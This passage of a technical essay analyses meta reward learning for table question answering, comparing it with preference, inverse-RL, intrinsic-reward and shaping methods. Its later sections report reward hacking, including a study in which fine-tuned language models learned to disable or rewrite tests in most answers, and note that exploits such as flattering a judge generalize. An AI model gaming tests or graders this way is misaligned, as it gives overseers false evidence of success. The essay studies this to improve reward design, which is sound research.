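where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The bracket is the usual objective, expected reward plus an entropy bonus. The weights now come from the policy itself, so it can abandon a success and lose nothing except some entropy.

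A policy could give each of the three programs that return "USA" from the medal table a probability of one third, or it could give one program 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. Both policies always succeed, so their expected reward is 1. With $\tau = 0.0051$, the value Agarwal and colleagues used for MAPOX on WikiSQL, the entropy bonus puts the even policy ahead by only 0.005. Under IML, the even policy scores −1.10 and the lopsided one −3.08, so training would quickly move toward the even policy.

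In their blog post, Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. One direction of the divergence gives a wide curve that covers both peaks, and the other gives a narrow curve over one of them.

IML spreads probability evenly over successful programs, which helps it search but makes it a poor way to train the final policy. On both benchmarks, IML found at least one successful program for a few percent more of the questions than MAPO did. For any given number up to a hundred, it also found that many successful programs for more questions, especially on WikiSQL. MAPOX pools the programs that IML and MAPO found, then uses MAPO to train a policy starting from that pool.

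This may also explain an older disagreement. One group found that IML beat expected reward on program synthesis, and another found the opposite on questions about Freebase, a large database of general facts. Agarwal and colleagues think both results were sound, since accidental success is less of a problem in program synthesis.

### How much of the gain came from the reward

WikiTableQuestions has 2,108 tables, and its questions can require several steps involving comparisons, superlatives and arithmetic. WikiSQL is much larger, with 24,241 tables and 80,654 questions, but its queries are simpler. They select a column, apply conditions and may count or average the result. WikiSQL also includes a correct program for each question, but Agarwal and colleagues did not use these programs.

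| Method | WikiTableQuestions, validation | WikiTableQuestions, test | WikiSQL, validation | WikiSQL, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 42.9 ± 0.5 | 71.8 ± 0.4 | 72.4 ± 0.3 |
| MAPOX | 42.6 ± 0.5 | 43.3 ± 0.4 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.4 |
| BoRL | 42.9 ± 0.6 | 43.8 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.2 |
| MeRL | 43.2 ± 0.5 | 44.1 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 0.1 | 74.8 ± 0.2 |

The paper's main gains over MAPO are 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 on WikiSQL. On WikiSQL, the wider search accounts for 1.8 of the 2.4 points and MeRL's reward for 0.6. On WikiTableQuestions, MeRL's reward accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 points. BoRL's reward added 0.5 points on WikiTableQuestions and nothing on WikiSQL.

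The gains of 0.8 and 0.6 points are three to four standard errors each, so they are unlikely to come from lucky training runs. They are also small, at eight and six more right answers per thousand questions. The 0.4-point gain from wider search on WikiTableQuestions is less certain, because it is within the noise and because MAPOX started from a trained MAPO policy while MAPO started from scratch. BoRL and MeRL had the same head start as MAPOX, so this does not affect their margins over MAPOX.

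Agarwal and colleagues also combined several policies into ensembles. Ten MeRL policies scored 46.9% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 46.3% for ten MAPO policies. On WikiSQL, five MeRL policies scored 76.9%, compared with 74.2% for five MAPO policies. Because the baseline is again MAPO, these margins include the benefit of wider search. On WikiTableQuestions, combining ten policies raised MAPO's score by 3.4 points, far more than a better reward did. On WikiSQL, however, a single MeRL policy did slightly better than the ensemble of five MAPO policies.

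### What the policies wrote

The scores count right answers, including accidental ones. To show a difference in the programs themselves, Agarwal and colleagues print three pairs. One pair, which Agarwal and colleagues also put on their conference poster, answers the question "Who was the first oldest living president?" The policy trained with MAPO wrote:

```
v0 = (first all_rows)
answer = (hop v0 r.president)
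```

The policy trained with MeRL wrote:

```
v0 = (argmin all_rows r.became_oldest_living_president-date)
answer = (hop v0 r.president)
```

The `hop` command looks up a column in the chosen row. The first program takes the top row of the table, which is right only because the table happens to be sorted by date. The second finds the earliest date. Both programs have two steps, but the second uses a column whose name closely matches the question, so the auxiliary reward can favour it. For the question about the densest tree in India, the MeRL policy likewise narrowed the table to India first.

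In all three pairs, both programs return the right answer, so these questions don't contribute to MeRL's lead in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues do not count how many of either policy's right answers were accidental. There is fairly good evidence that MeRL gets more answers right, but only the three chosen examples and the maze support the claim that it gets them right for better reasons.

The learned reward gave higher scores to programs that were shorter and matched more of the question's entities, as the designers expected. The paper does not report the weights.

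### Repairing the policy after training

Agarwal and colleagues used WikiTableQuestions to test whether the same features could help as much without any new training. They took finished MAPOX policies, generated candidate programs for each question with beam search, and used a weighted sum of the features to pick the best one. They chose the weights to maximize success on the validation set.

Test accuracy fell by 3.0 points with the features alone. It rose by 0.2 points when the weighted sum also included the policy's probability for each program. MeRL gained 0.8 points from the same starting point.

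All three methods use the same features and the same validation questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of when the features are used. They helped more as a reward during training than as a filter afterwards. The fall of 3.0 points is weak evidence for this, however, because the re-ranker had to work without the outcome reward, which screens out wrong programs during training. The version that includes the policy's probability is a fairer comparison, and MeRL beats it by 0.6 points.

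Another useful control would have been a policy trained on the same features with weights chosen by hand, but Agarwal and colleagues did not include one. The learned weights had the expected signs, so a sensible guess might have done nearly as well. The experiments show that an auxiliary reward of this kind can help on table questions, but not how much of the help came from tuning it on held-out performance.

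### Other ways to gain a few points

Ni, Yin and Neubig (2019), in *Merging Weak and Active Supervision for Semantic Parsing*, trained the MAPO parser on WikiSQL with a correct program for every question and reached 80.3%. That is a rough upper limit for this parser, 5.5 points above MeRL.

Ni and colleagues also noticed that the parser's grammar could not express some of the queries in WikiSQL. Widening the grammar raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.6% with no change to the reward, a larger gain than wider search and MeRL achieved together. Correct programs for 100 training questions then added 0.7 points, and programs for 1,000 questions added 3.0. On WikiTableQuestions, where people had to write the programs, 100 programs raised a well-initialized parser's accuracy from 42.7% to 43.2%. MeRL's reward thus helped about as much as 100 annotated programs, which an expert could presumably write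 in a few days. Ni and colleagues asked for programs only where the parser had found no successful one, so much of their gain probably came from better search rather than from ruling out programs that reached the right answer by accident.

Pretraining had a much larger effect. *TaBERT* (2020) keeps MAPO's training but replaces the part of the network that reads the question and the columns with a model pretrained on text and tables. Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose from 43.1% to 51.8%, a gain about eleven times that from MeRL's reward. *GraPPa* (2020) reports 52.7% with a different parser and pretraining method, and 84.7% on WikiSQL when trained on answers alone. The paper suggests that pretraining helps against spurious programs. This makes sense because a network that already associates "most silver" with the highest number in the silver column will probably find the correct program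 early and start reinforcing it before the accidental ones.

*TaBERT* and *GraPPa* both list MeRL's scores for comparison, but neither combines MeRL's reward with a pretrained network, so it is unknown whether the gains from the two would add up. The code is public, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the original team has rerun or extended the method on these two benchmarks.

Later papers on spurious programs in table question answering took other approaches. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (2021) trains a second model to reconstruct the question from a program, since a correct program should carry more information about its question than one that is right by accident. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) discards programs whose execution results differ greatly from those of the other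 candidates. Both try to detect spurious programs from the programs themselves, without using the trained policy's performance on held-out questions.

### Accuracy on the two benchmarks now

By late 2025, language models that reason in words had roughly doubled the 2019 accuracy on WikiTableQuestions. *STaR* (Zhang and Luo, 2025) reports 92.3% for its 8-billion-parameter model and 90.1% for GPT-5, when each system samples eight answers per question and a selection rule picks one. The *STaR* model reads the table as text and was trained first on worked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and then by reinforcement learning. *MoCA-Agent* (2026), which writes code to answer the question, reaches 81.4% with an open 27-billion-parameter model.

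The reward that Zhang and Luo use is still underspecified. Half of it is for a fully correct answer, 0.3 is for an answer that overlaps with the correct one, and 0.2 is for the right format. None of it depends on how the model reached the answer. Even so, reinforcement learning on this reward alone took a model with only 0.6 billion parameters from 36% to 71%. Accidental success evidently did not prevent large gains on new tables once the policy started from a pretrained language model. (Such models may also have seen some of these Wikipedia pages in pretraining, which would make the tables less new to them.)

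WikiSQL is now a minor benchmark. In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) released a cleaned version. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on it without being given any examples, and several models with under 5 billion parameters scored above 90% after training on the correct queries. On the original dataset, *SQuaD-SQL* (2026) reports 86.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though it may measure accuracy differently from the 2019 paper.

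At these levels, mistakes in the answer keys start to matter. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) corrects some clear errors in the WikiTableQuestions test set, which raises the scores of all the models it evaluates. In WikiSQL, Pihulski and colleagues found that the reference query for a question about how many people attended a game against the Twins counts the rows instead of adding up the attendance. An agent that learned from this answer would get no reward for the correct program and full reward for the wrong one, and an auxiliary reward that is zero whenever the outcome reward is zero could not correct this.

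## How this differs from learning rewards from preferences, demonstrations or returns

Held-out success is one of the less common sources for learning a reward. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their method with learning rewards from expert demonstrations, from human feedback, and from the task reward that an agent earns as it trains. These approaches differ in the data used to fit the reward, the loss that the fitting minimizes, and what a perfect fit would mean.

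| Source of the reward | Data | Loss | Meaning of a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Pairs of responses, with a person's choice between them | Error in predicting the choices | The reward predicts how often people prefer one response to another |
| Demonstrations | Solutions by an expert | The policy's average reward minus the expert's | The trained policy matches the expert, so no reward of the same form separates them |
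| Returns | The agent's own experience of the task | Negative of the task reward that the agent earns in training | No other reward of the same form would help this agent earn more |
| Plain data | Inputs with their observed outputs | Negative log-probability of those outputs under the trained model | The trained model reproduces the distribution of the data |
| Held-out success | Contexts kept out of training, with their answers | Negative of the trained policy's success on them | No other reward of the same form produces a policy that does better on the validation set |

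In every row except the first, the loss depends on a policy or model that trains on the reward, so meta reward learning shares its two-loop structure with most of the other methods. It differs in where researchers measure the trained policy and what they measure it against.

### Predicting what people prefer

Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, $a^+$, to the other, $a^-$. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set beside the objectives of other methods:

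$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(a^+ \mid x) - R_\phi(a^- \mid x)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two rewards into a predicted probability that the person picks $a^+$. If a reward model gives the most-silver program 0.8 and the most-gold program 0.3, it predicts that 62% of people will prefer the first. If 90% do, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the gap.

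The policy's parameters $\theta$ do not appear in this loss. Researchers normally fit the reward model before training the policy on it, so the fit does not depend on how well the policy later performs on new tasks. They often hold out some comparisons, but this only checks whether the reward model predicts new judgements. A reward model could predict these well and still produce a policy that generalizes badly. In Bahrpeyma's survey, preference-based reward learning and two-loop shaping are separate families.

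A reward learned from preferences can capture qualities that validation success cannot, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is polite, because no automatic checker scores them. Preferences can also settle some cases of accidental success directly. The 2019 features cannot separate the two programs for the question about languages with at least 20,000 speakers, but a person who reads both can see which one means "at least". The person has to see the programs, because both return "USA" and a comparison of the answers alone is as underspecified as the outcome reward.

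### Inferring a reward from an expert's work

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. It assumes that the expert is close to optimal under some unknown reward. Fanconi and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{expert}}\big[R_\phi(a \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(a \mid x)\big].$$

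The outer loop maximizes how much more reward the expert earns than the policy, and the inner loop trains the policy to reduce that difference. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the difference is zero for every $\phi$, so the match does not identify which reward motivated the expert.

Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL) applies this approach to language models that write out their reasoning. The demonstrations are worked solutions by people or other language models. A classifier gives each token in a solution a probability $D$ of belonging to good reasoning. The token's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is about 2.2 when $D$ is 0.9, zero when it is 0.5 and −2.2 when it is 0.1. The policy trains on the average reward of its own solutions, and its updates alternate with the classifier's.

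If the classifier only had to separate the expert's solutions from the policy's, it could do so by style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count a policy's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and expert solutions to which the researchers added errors.

R-AIRL was compared with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the expert token by token. The tests used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions, covering school arithmetic (GSM8K), medicine (MedReason) and a mixture of subjects (MMLU-Pro). The simplest version of R-AIRL, which applies the classifier only to the last token, beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. On arithmetic, all three models gained 14 to 16 percentage points over fine-tuning. The other four gains were under 2 points,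 which is within the margins of error, so the evidence outside arithmetic is weak.

Training the classifier on every token was less stable. With Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, accuracy was 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for the last-token version. But a reward for every token can locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct arithmetic solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward from one token to the next. For the best model, the drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Unlike a preference between whole answers or a validation score, a demonstration shows the steps of a good solution as well as its end.

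R-AIRL needs no separate answer checker, but it uses the expert's final answers for much the same purpose. If a policy reaches the right answer by luck, its solution goes into the good set, just as it would earn an outcome reward of 1. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that matching answers can miss errors in the reasoning, and the corrupted expert solutions partly address this.

They also tracked accuracy on held-out problems during training but used it only as a diagnostic. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while held-out accuracy did not. An outer loop of the 2019 kind would count that against the reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has no term for it. (Gradient-Aligned Reward also uses expert solutions, but it compares gradients and fits no reward.)

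### Rewards that help an agent earn more as it learns

The family closest to meta reward learning began with an analogy to evolution. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but it has also given them a taste for exploration and play, presumably because animals with that taste left more offspring. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), turn this into a design problem. Let $F(h)$ be the fitness of an agent's complete history $h$ in an environment $E$, and let $P$ be the distribution of environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well. The optimal reward is

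$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where $h$ depends on $r$ because the agent learns from $r$ throughout its life. Fitness covers the entire history, including early mistakes, so a reward that speeds up learning scores well even if the agent would eventually have learned the same behaviour without it. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates rewards for reaching a goal from rewards for things like curiosity. Some rewarded behaviour leads to fitness more directly than other behaviour, and the difference is one of degree.

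The early work searched exhaustively through small sets of rewards. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) replaced the search with a gradient method called LIRPG. An extrinsic reward defines the task, and a neural network computes an additional, intrinsic reward at every step. The policy takes one gradient step on a weighted sum of the two. LIRPG then differentiates through that step, as MeRL does, and adjusts the reward network so that the updated policy would earn more extrinsic reward.

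LIRPG estimates this extrinsic reward on the episode the policy has just trained on, correcting for the policy update since then. MeRL uses validation contexts instead, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as the difference between the two methods.

Held-out success can train a reward to rank two programs that do equally well in training, even though nobody has compared them or shown the agent a correct one. In the medal table example, suppose a policy gives the most-gold program a probability of 0.9 and the most-silver program 0.1. This policy always succeeds on the original table, so an outer loop that measures success there has nothing to improve. When the silver counts of the USA and Britain are exchanged, the same policy succeeds 10% of the time, so an outer loop that measures success on the altered table would favour any reward that shifts probability towards the most-silver program.

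LIRPG's strength is step-by-step guidance. On all 15 Atari games, agents with the learned reward beat agents trained on game score alone, and in nine games they did so by more than 10% on a scale set by human scores. The comparison favors LIRPG, because Zheng and colleagues report its best result from up to 24 settings for each game, while the ordinary agent used default settings.

The tests on five simulated robots are fairer because they used the same settings for every robot. The researchers held back the task reward and gave it to the agent every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the four-legged "ant". In three of the five tasks, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards. The learned reward evidently captured what the task required and could provide that information at every step.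 All these scores come from the environments in which the agents trained.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) criticizes LIRPG for considering only one task and only the current episode. Its outer loop instead maximizes the extrinsic reward over an agent's entire lifetime, averaged over many lifetimes. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a newly drawn task, and only the reward function carries over. In one domain, an invisible goal stays in the same place for 200 episodes. A good reward should encourage the agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, then to go straight back to it in later episodes.

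These rewards remained useful for other kinds of agents and in environments that responded differently to the agent's actions, where policies transferred from earlier training did not generalize well. Zheng and colleagues say this is because a reward captures what an agent should do, while a policy captures how to do it. However, their agents keep learning from the reward in each new task, and the table agent gets no reward at test time.

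A reward chosen for its results on training tasks can also help on an unseen task. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards in small grid puzzles with keys and doors. Each reward had 12 parameters, which set how much the agent earned for seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. The outer loop maximized the success rate on two puzzles, averaged over training. On a third puzzle, agents with the selected reward learned better than agents trained on the task reward alone.

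Agents with the selected reward solved the puzzle in only four of 20 runs, while agents with a reward hand-designed around its key and locked door solved it in all 20. The selected reward also did not protect against an exploit that did not exist during the search.

### How far to trust a designer's hints

Two further methods begin with a reward that a designer has already written and learn how much to use it. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) train the policy on

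$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $f$ is the designer's extra reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $z_\phi$ is a learned weight. Their method is called BiPaRS, and its outer loop maximizes the expected true reward. In one of their tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart and loses a point if the pole falls. The designer adds 0.1 whenever the agent pushes towards the side on which the pole is leaning, which is good advice. If the advice were bad, the weight could go to zero, or below zero so that the agent did the opposite. Hu and colleagues report that BiPaRS turned some harmful hints into helpful ones in this way.

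The weight in BiPaRS depends on the state and the action, so the same hint can affect the reward in one situation and have no effect in another. The 2019 auxiliary reward uses the same weights in every context.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, learn a mixture of the task's primary reward, the designer's auxiliary reward and a correction term. Their outer loop maximizes

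$$J_{\text{primary}}(\theta) - c\,\gamma.$$

The first term is the trained policy's total primary reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the policy trains with, and $c$ is a constant. Without the penalty on $\gamma$, ignoring the designer's advice could be one of several equally good solutions, even when the advice would help the agent learn faster. With a discount factor of 0.5, a goal ten steps away is discounted to about a thousandth of its value, so an agent can reach it only if the learned reward gives useful signals along the way. The penalty therefore favours rewards that give prompt feedback. If the advice is harmful, the outer loop can still set its weight to zero.

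Gupta and colleagues also show that potential-based hints, the kind that cannot change which policies are best, leave the average policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Such hints may therefore not help an agent that learns by policy gradients, which is a reason to use hints that could change the best policies and to learn how much to rely on them.

Both methods suit a task whose reward is right but slow to learn from. They would not correct a hint that favoured the most-gold program if gold and silver had the same leader in every training table. The program would earn the full primary reward on those tables, so the outer loop would get no signal to reduce the hint's weight.

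### A reward from plain data

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a model to data. It chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, restate it as a problem with two loops:

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*(r)}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \theta^*(r) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(\hat y, y)\big] + \lambda H(p_\theta).$$

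The inner loop trains a model to produce outputs $\hat y$ that earn a high reward when compared with the observed output $y$, plus an entropy bonus weighted by $\lambda$, which plays the role of $\tau$ in MeRL. The outer loop maximizes the log-probability that the trained model gives to the data. The motivation is that reinforcement learning seems to preserve a language model's earlier knowledge better than likelihood training, but it needs a reward, and most datasets lack one.

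Benechehab and colleagues solve one case exactly. The outputs follow a normal distribution with mean $\Lambda x$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the model is normal with mean $Ax$ and covariance $B$. The reward is

$$r(\hat y, y) = -(\hat y - y)^{\top} U\, (\hat y - y),$$

where the matrix $U$ sets the price of an error in each direction. Whatever the prices, the inner loop does best with the right mean, $A = \Lambda$. The part of its objective that depends on $B$ is $-\operatorname{tr}(UB) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log\det B$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $B = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}U^{-1}$, so higher prices produce a narrower spread of outputs. The likelihood of the data is highest when that spread matches the real one, $B = \Sigma$, and therefore

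$$U^* = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

For example, take $\lambda = 0.2$ and two independent outputs with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best reward penalizes the first output by 0.025 times its squared error and the second by 0.4 times its squared error, so the same error gets 16 times the penalty on the less noisy output. This family can learn specifically how heavily to penalize an error given how noisy the data are.

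With this reward, the inner loop also minimizes KL(model ‖ data), the same direction of KL divergence as in the usual reinforcement learning objective. Here, though, both distributions are normal, and the model matches the data exactly at the minimum.

The solution is unique only because the model's variance can differ by direction. If the variance has to be the same in every direction, many matrices $U$ are equally good, and the data determine only the sum of their diagonal entries. An outer loop can learn about a reward only through the reward's effects on the policy, so a more limited policy leaves more of the reward undetermined. Likewise, in meta reward learning, validation scores should not distinguish between two settings of $\phi$ that produce the same policy.

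Both loops use the same data, so the formulation doesn't require success on new contexts. The reward also compares only outputs, not how the model arrived at them. The most-gold program outputs "USA", which matches the answer in the data.

### Two cases on the boundary

Some methods combine these families. Koo and colleagues use the structure of meta reward learning to tune how a reward model's score is spread over the words of an answer. But their held-out score comes from the same reward model, so all the information about what makes an answer good still comes from preferences. With a perfect fit, the policy would score well under the reward model on new prompts, but people might not agree with those scores. If the outer loop used checked answers instead, the method would belong fully to the held-out family, because errors in the reward model could then lower the validation score.

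Example reweighting, from supervised learning, is a closer call. Suppose many labels in a large training set are wrong, but researchers also have a small validation set with clean labels. They give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ and tune the weights so that the trained model does well on the clean set. With one training step of size $\alpha$, the derivative of the validation loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta')^{\top}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

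where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. If a photo of a cat carries the label "dog", learning from it will usually make the model worse on clean photos, so its weight falls. This is the same product of gradients that MeRL computes for a stored success. Agarwal and colleagues mention two reweighting methods from 2018 and describe BoRL as closely related to one of them.

When the policy learns from a fixed buffer, as in the maze, MeRL is in effect a reweighting method in which each stored trajectory is a training example and the auxiliary reward is its weight. Unlike a list of separate weights, the auxiliary reward can also score new trajectories, such as newly found programs, from their features. Tuning its few shared parameters also takes less validation data than tuning thousands of separate weights.

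The validation data also differ. Example reweighting relies on clean validation labels, which in the table task would be a correct program for each question. MeRL has only the answers, so its validation buffer can contain spurious programs too. MeRL can be described as example reweighting with a weighting rule that extends to new examples and less reliable validation data.

### What people still supply

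Agarwal and colleagues call it an open problem to distinguish purposeful from accidental success "without human supervision", and they present their method as a way to discount some accidental successes. The method works without supervision in the narrow sense that nobody marks a program as right or wrong, ranks two programs or writes one for the agent to imitate. Their more careful claim, that the method uses no demonstrations of trajectories or goals, is accurate.

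But people still supply the answer to every training and validation question. Experts also design the features, and in the maze task the researchers put the correct path into each training buffer.

People also choose how to split the data between training and validation, and that split determines which coincidences the outer loop can detect. If gold and silver had the same leader in every validation table, the program that picks the leader in gold would score as well there as the one that picks the leader in silver.

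Meta reward learning therefore still depends on human supervision, though of a kind that takes less expertise. Anyone who can read a medal table can supply the answer "USA", while writing the correct program takes someone who knows the query language. Less obviously, the method also needs experts to design new features for each kind of task. None of the 11 features for table questions appears among the 272 for the maze. A preference model or an R-AIRL classifier takes the response itself as input and needs no such list, but it requires people's judgements or an expert's solutions.

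## Does failure on new tasks reveal accidental success?

Meta reward learning depends on the hypothesis of Agarwal and colleagues that accidental successes in training make a policy worse on new contexts. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Training on spurious trajectories teaches the policy a rule that differs from the intended one.
2. That rule fails more often than the intended one on new contexts.
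3. The validation score registers the extra failures.
4. The features of the auxiliary reward can tell the two kinds of success apart.

If all four hold, a setting of $\phi$ that raises validation success should do so at least partly by giving spurious trajectories less reward.

### From a lucky success to a wrong rule

A policy may learn very little from a single accidental success. If one maze path includes a pointless step left and back, training on it makes that detour slightly more probable, and training on all the direct paths makes it less probable again. The policy can learn a general rule from accidental successes only if they resemble each other.

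*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives language models an arithmetic puzzle in two Python files. One file states the puzzle, which is to reach a target number using each of the given numbers exactly once. The other tests the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes. The researchers also check each answer against the original puzzle, but they don't use that result in training.

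Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) had passed by tampering. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions they kept, then trained them by reinforcement learning on new puzzles. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had not learned to tamper from reinforcement learning alone. After both steps, it tampered in 96.3% of its answers, nearly always by disabling the test. When the researchers removed the tampered solutions and repeated the procedure, tampering stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

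So a little over 1% of the successes was enough to change which rule this model learned. But Llama3.1-8B hardly ever tampered after the same fine-tuning, and only two of eight models trained without it learned to tamper. The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B tampered in under 20% of its answers after the original fine-tuning, but in about 80% when at least 5% of a smaller set of 2,000 solutions were tampered with. The proportion is much higher still for a table question, where spurious programs can far outnumber correct ones. The first premise therefore looks true as a tendency, and the maze agent's 23-point drop from spurious trajectories also supports it.

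### Wrong rules that work on new contexts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, explain why a wrong rule should eventually fail. Sound reasoning relies on principles, such as the rules of arithmetic, that hold however a question is worded. A shortcut, such as applying a fixed formula whenever the word "average" appears, works only on questions where that formula happens to be the right one. The researchers report that models trained with current methods often fail when questions are rephrased, made harder or given distracting details.

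But this account comes close to making the second premise true by definition. If genuine reasoning is whatever still works when the context changes, then anything else must fail in some context. Meta reward learning depends on whether that failure occurs in the held-out contexts.

In the question about the first oldest living president, one program picked the top row and the other picked the earliest date. If every table in the data is in date order, the two programs return the same answer on every training, validation and test table, so no validation score can separate them. Collecting more tables wouldn't help if Wikipedia's editors usually list events by date. Shuffling the rows of the validation tables would help, because it can change which row is on top but not which date is earliest. However, it would also invalidate any question about which entry comes first in the list, and someone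 would have to suspect the shortcut before they thought of shuffling.

A correct rule can even lose to a crude one. Let $s$ be the share of new contexts in which a rule gives the right answer, and let $q$ be the probability that a policy trained on the rule manages to apply it in a new context. If one ignores lucky mistakes, validation success is roughly

$$V \approx q\,s.$$

The intended rule has $s = 1$, so it scores higher only if its $q$ is larger than the shortcut's $q\,s$. To find the earliest date, the policy has to pick the right column, whose name it may never have seen. Suppose it does this 70% of the time. Picking the top row doesn't require choosing a column, so the shortcut has $q = 1$. Suppose also that the top row is right in 85% of tables, so $s = 0.85$. The intended rule then scores 0.70 and the shortcut 0.85, so the outer loop favours the shortcut. If the tables have ten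 rows and the rows are shuffled, the shortcut's score drops to 0.10, well below the intended rule's.

Whether 0.85 is the wrong choice depends on what the designer wants. Picking the top row is the better rule if the designer only needs right answers about Wikipedia tables, but it can give wrong answers on a company's tables, which may be in any order, and the designer can't detect this problem from the validation score.

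The example also shows that a policy can fail on a new table even after learning from good programs, so one failure is weak evidence about whether any particular training success was accidental. The outer loop has better evidence because it compares settings of $\phi$. If every candidate policy fails because of the same unfamiliar column name, all their scores fall equally and the comparison doesn't change.

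### Accidents on the validation questions

The third premise has an obvious weakness because a policy can also get a validation question right by accident. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the auxiliary reward affects validation success only through what the policy learns from other contexts.

The reply works for accidents that are specific to one question. Suppose the answer to a validation question happens to be in the third row of its table. A policy trained directly on that question could learn to pick the third row. Under meta reward learning, the policy trains only on the training questions, where picking the third row rarely succeeds, so no setting of $\phi$ is likely to teach it to do so.

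It does not work for accidents that the training and validation sets share. If gold and silver have the same leader in every table of both sets, the most-gold program counts as a success throughout, and MeRL gives its features more weight. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The more often a shortcut succeeds in both sets, the weaker the signal against it. (A small validation set can also mislead through sheer chance, which is a separate problem.)

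Unfortunately, the shared accidents are also the most important to catch. A policy rarely learns anything general from a one-off coincidence, for the same reason that the outer loop rarely rewards it.

### Features that separate them, with the wrong sign

The 2019 features cannot always distinguish a correct program from a spurious one, as in the question about languages with at least 20,000 speakers. A more powerful scorer is the obvious fix, but it could pick up the bias of whatever it learns from.

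Wang and colleagues tested this on solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to mathematics and coding problems. They judged the final answer and the reasoning separately, then scored the solutions with the outcome reward and with two process reward models, which are neural networks trained to grade individual steps. Both kinds of score tracked the final answer much more closely than the quality of the reasoning. Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning scored about as high as sound solutions, while sound reasoning with a slip at the end scored little higher than solutions that were wrong throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because people usually train process reward models on solutions already sorted by final answer.

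In *Countdown-Code* the features are no obstacle at all. Every exploit there involves changing something in the files that the model should have left alone, and comparing the files before and after catches it. Let $t$ be 1 if the model tampered and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R_\phi = (1 - p\,t)\,R$$

is an auxiliary reward of the 2019 form, a weighted sum behind a gate, with a single weight $p$ to tune. A positive $p$ penalizes tampering, and at $p = 1$ tampering earns nothing.

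Suppose an outer loop chooses $p$ by the trained policy's pass rate on held-out puzzles. The model that learned to tamper passes at least 96% of the time, compared with about 78% for the one that learned from clean solutions. The outer loop would therefore make $p$ negative, which adds reward for tampering. This sign is wrong even though the feature separates the two kinds of success perfectly, because the validation score has the same loophole as the training reward.

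### Exploits that work everywhere

The main objection to using held-out success as a guide is that some exploits also work on new tasks. The most-gold program relies on a coincidence in the table that is unlikely to recur in new tables. But rewriting the test works wherever the model can edit the test, and flattering a judge works on any question that the same judge grades. These exploits generalize better than honest skill because harder tasks don't make them harder to carry out.

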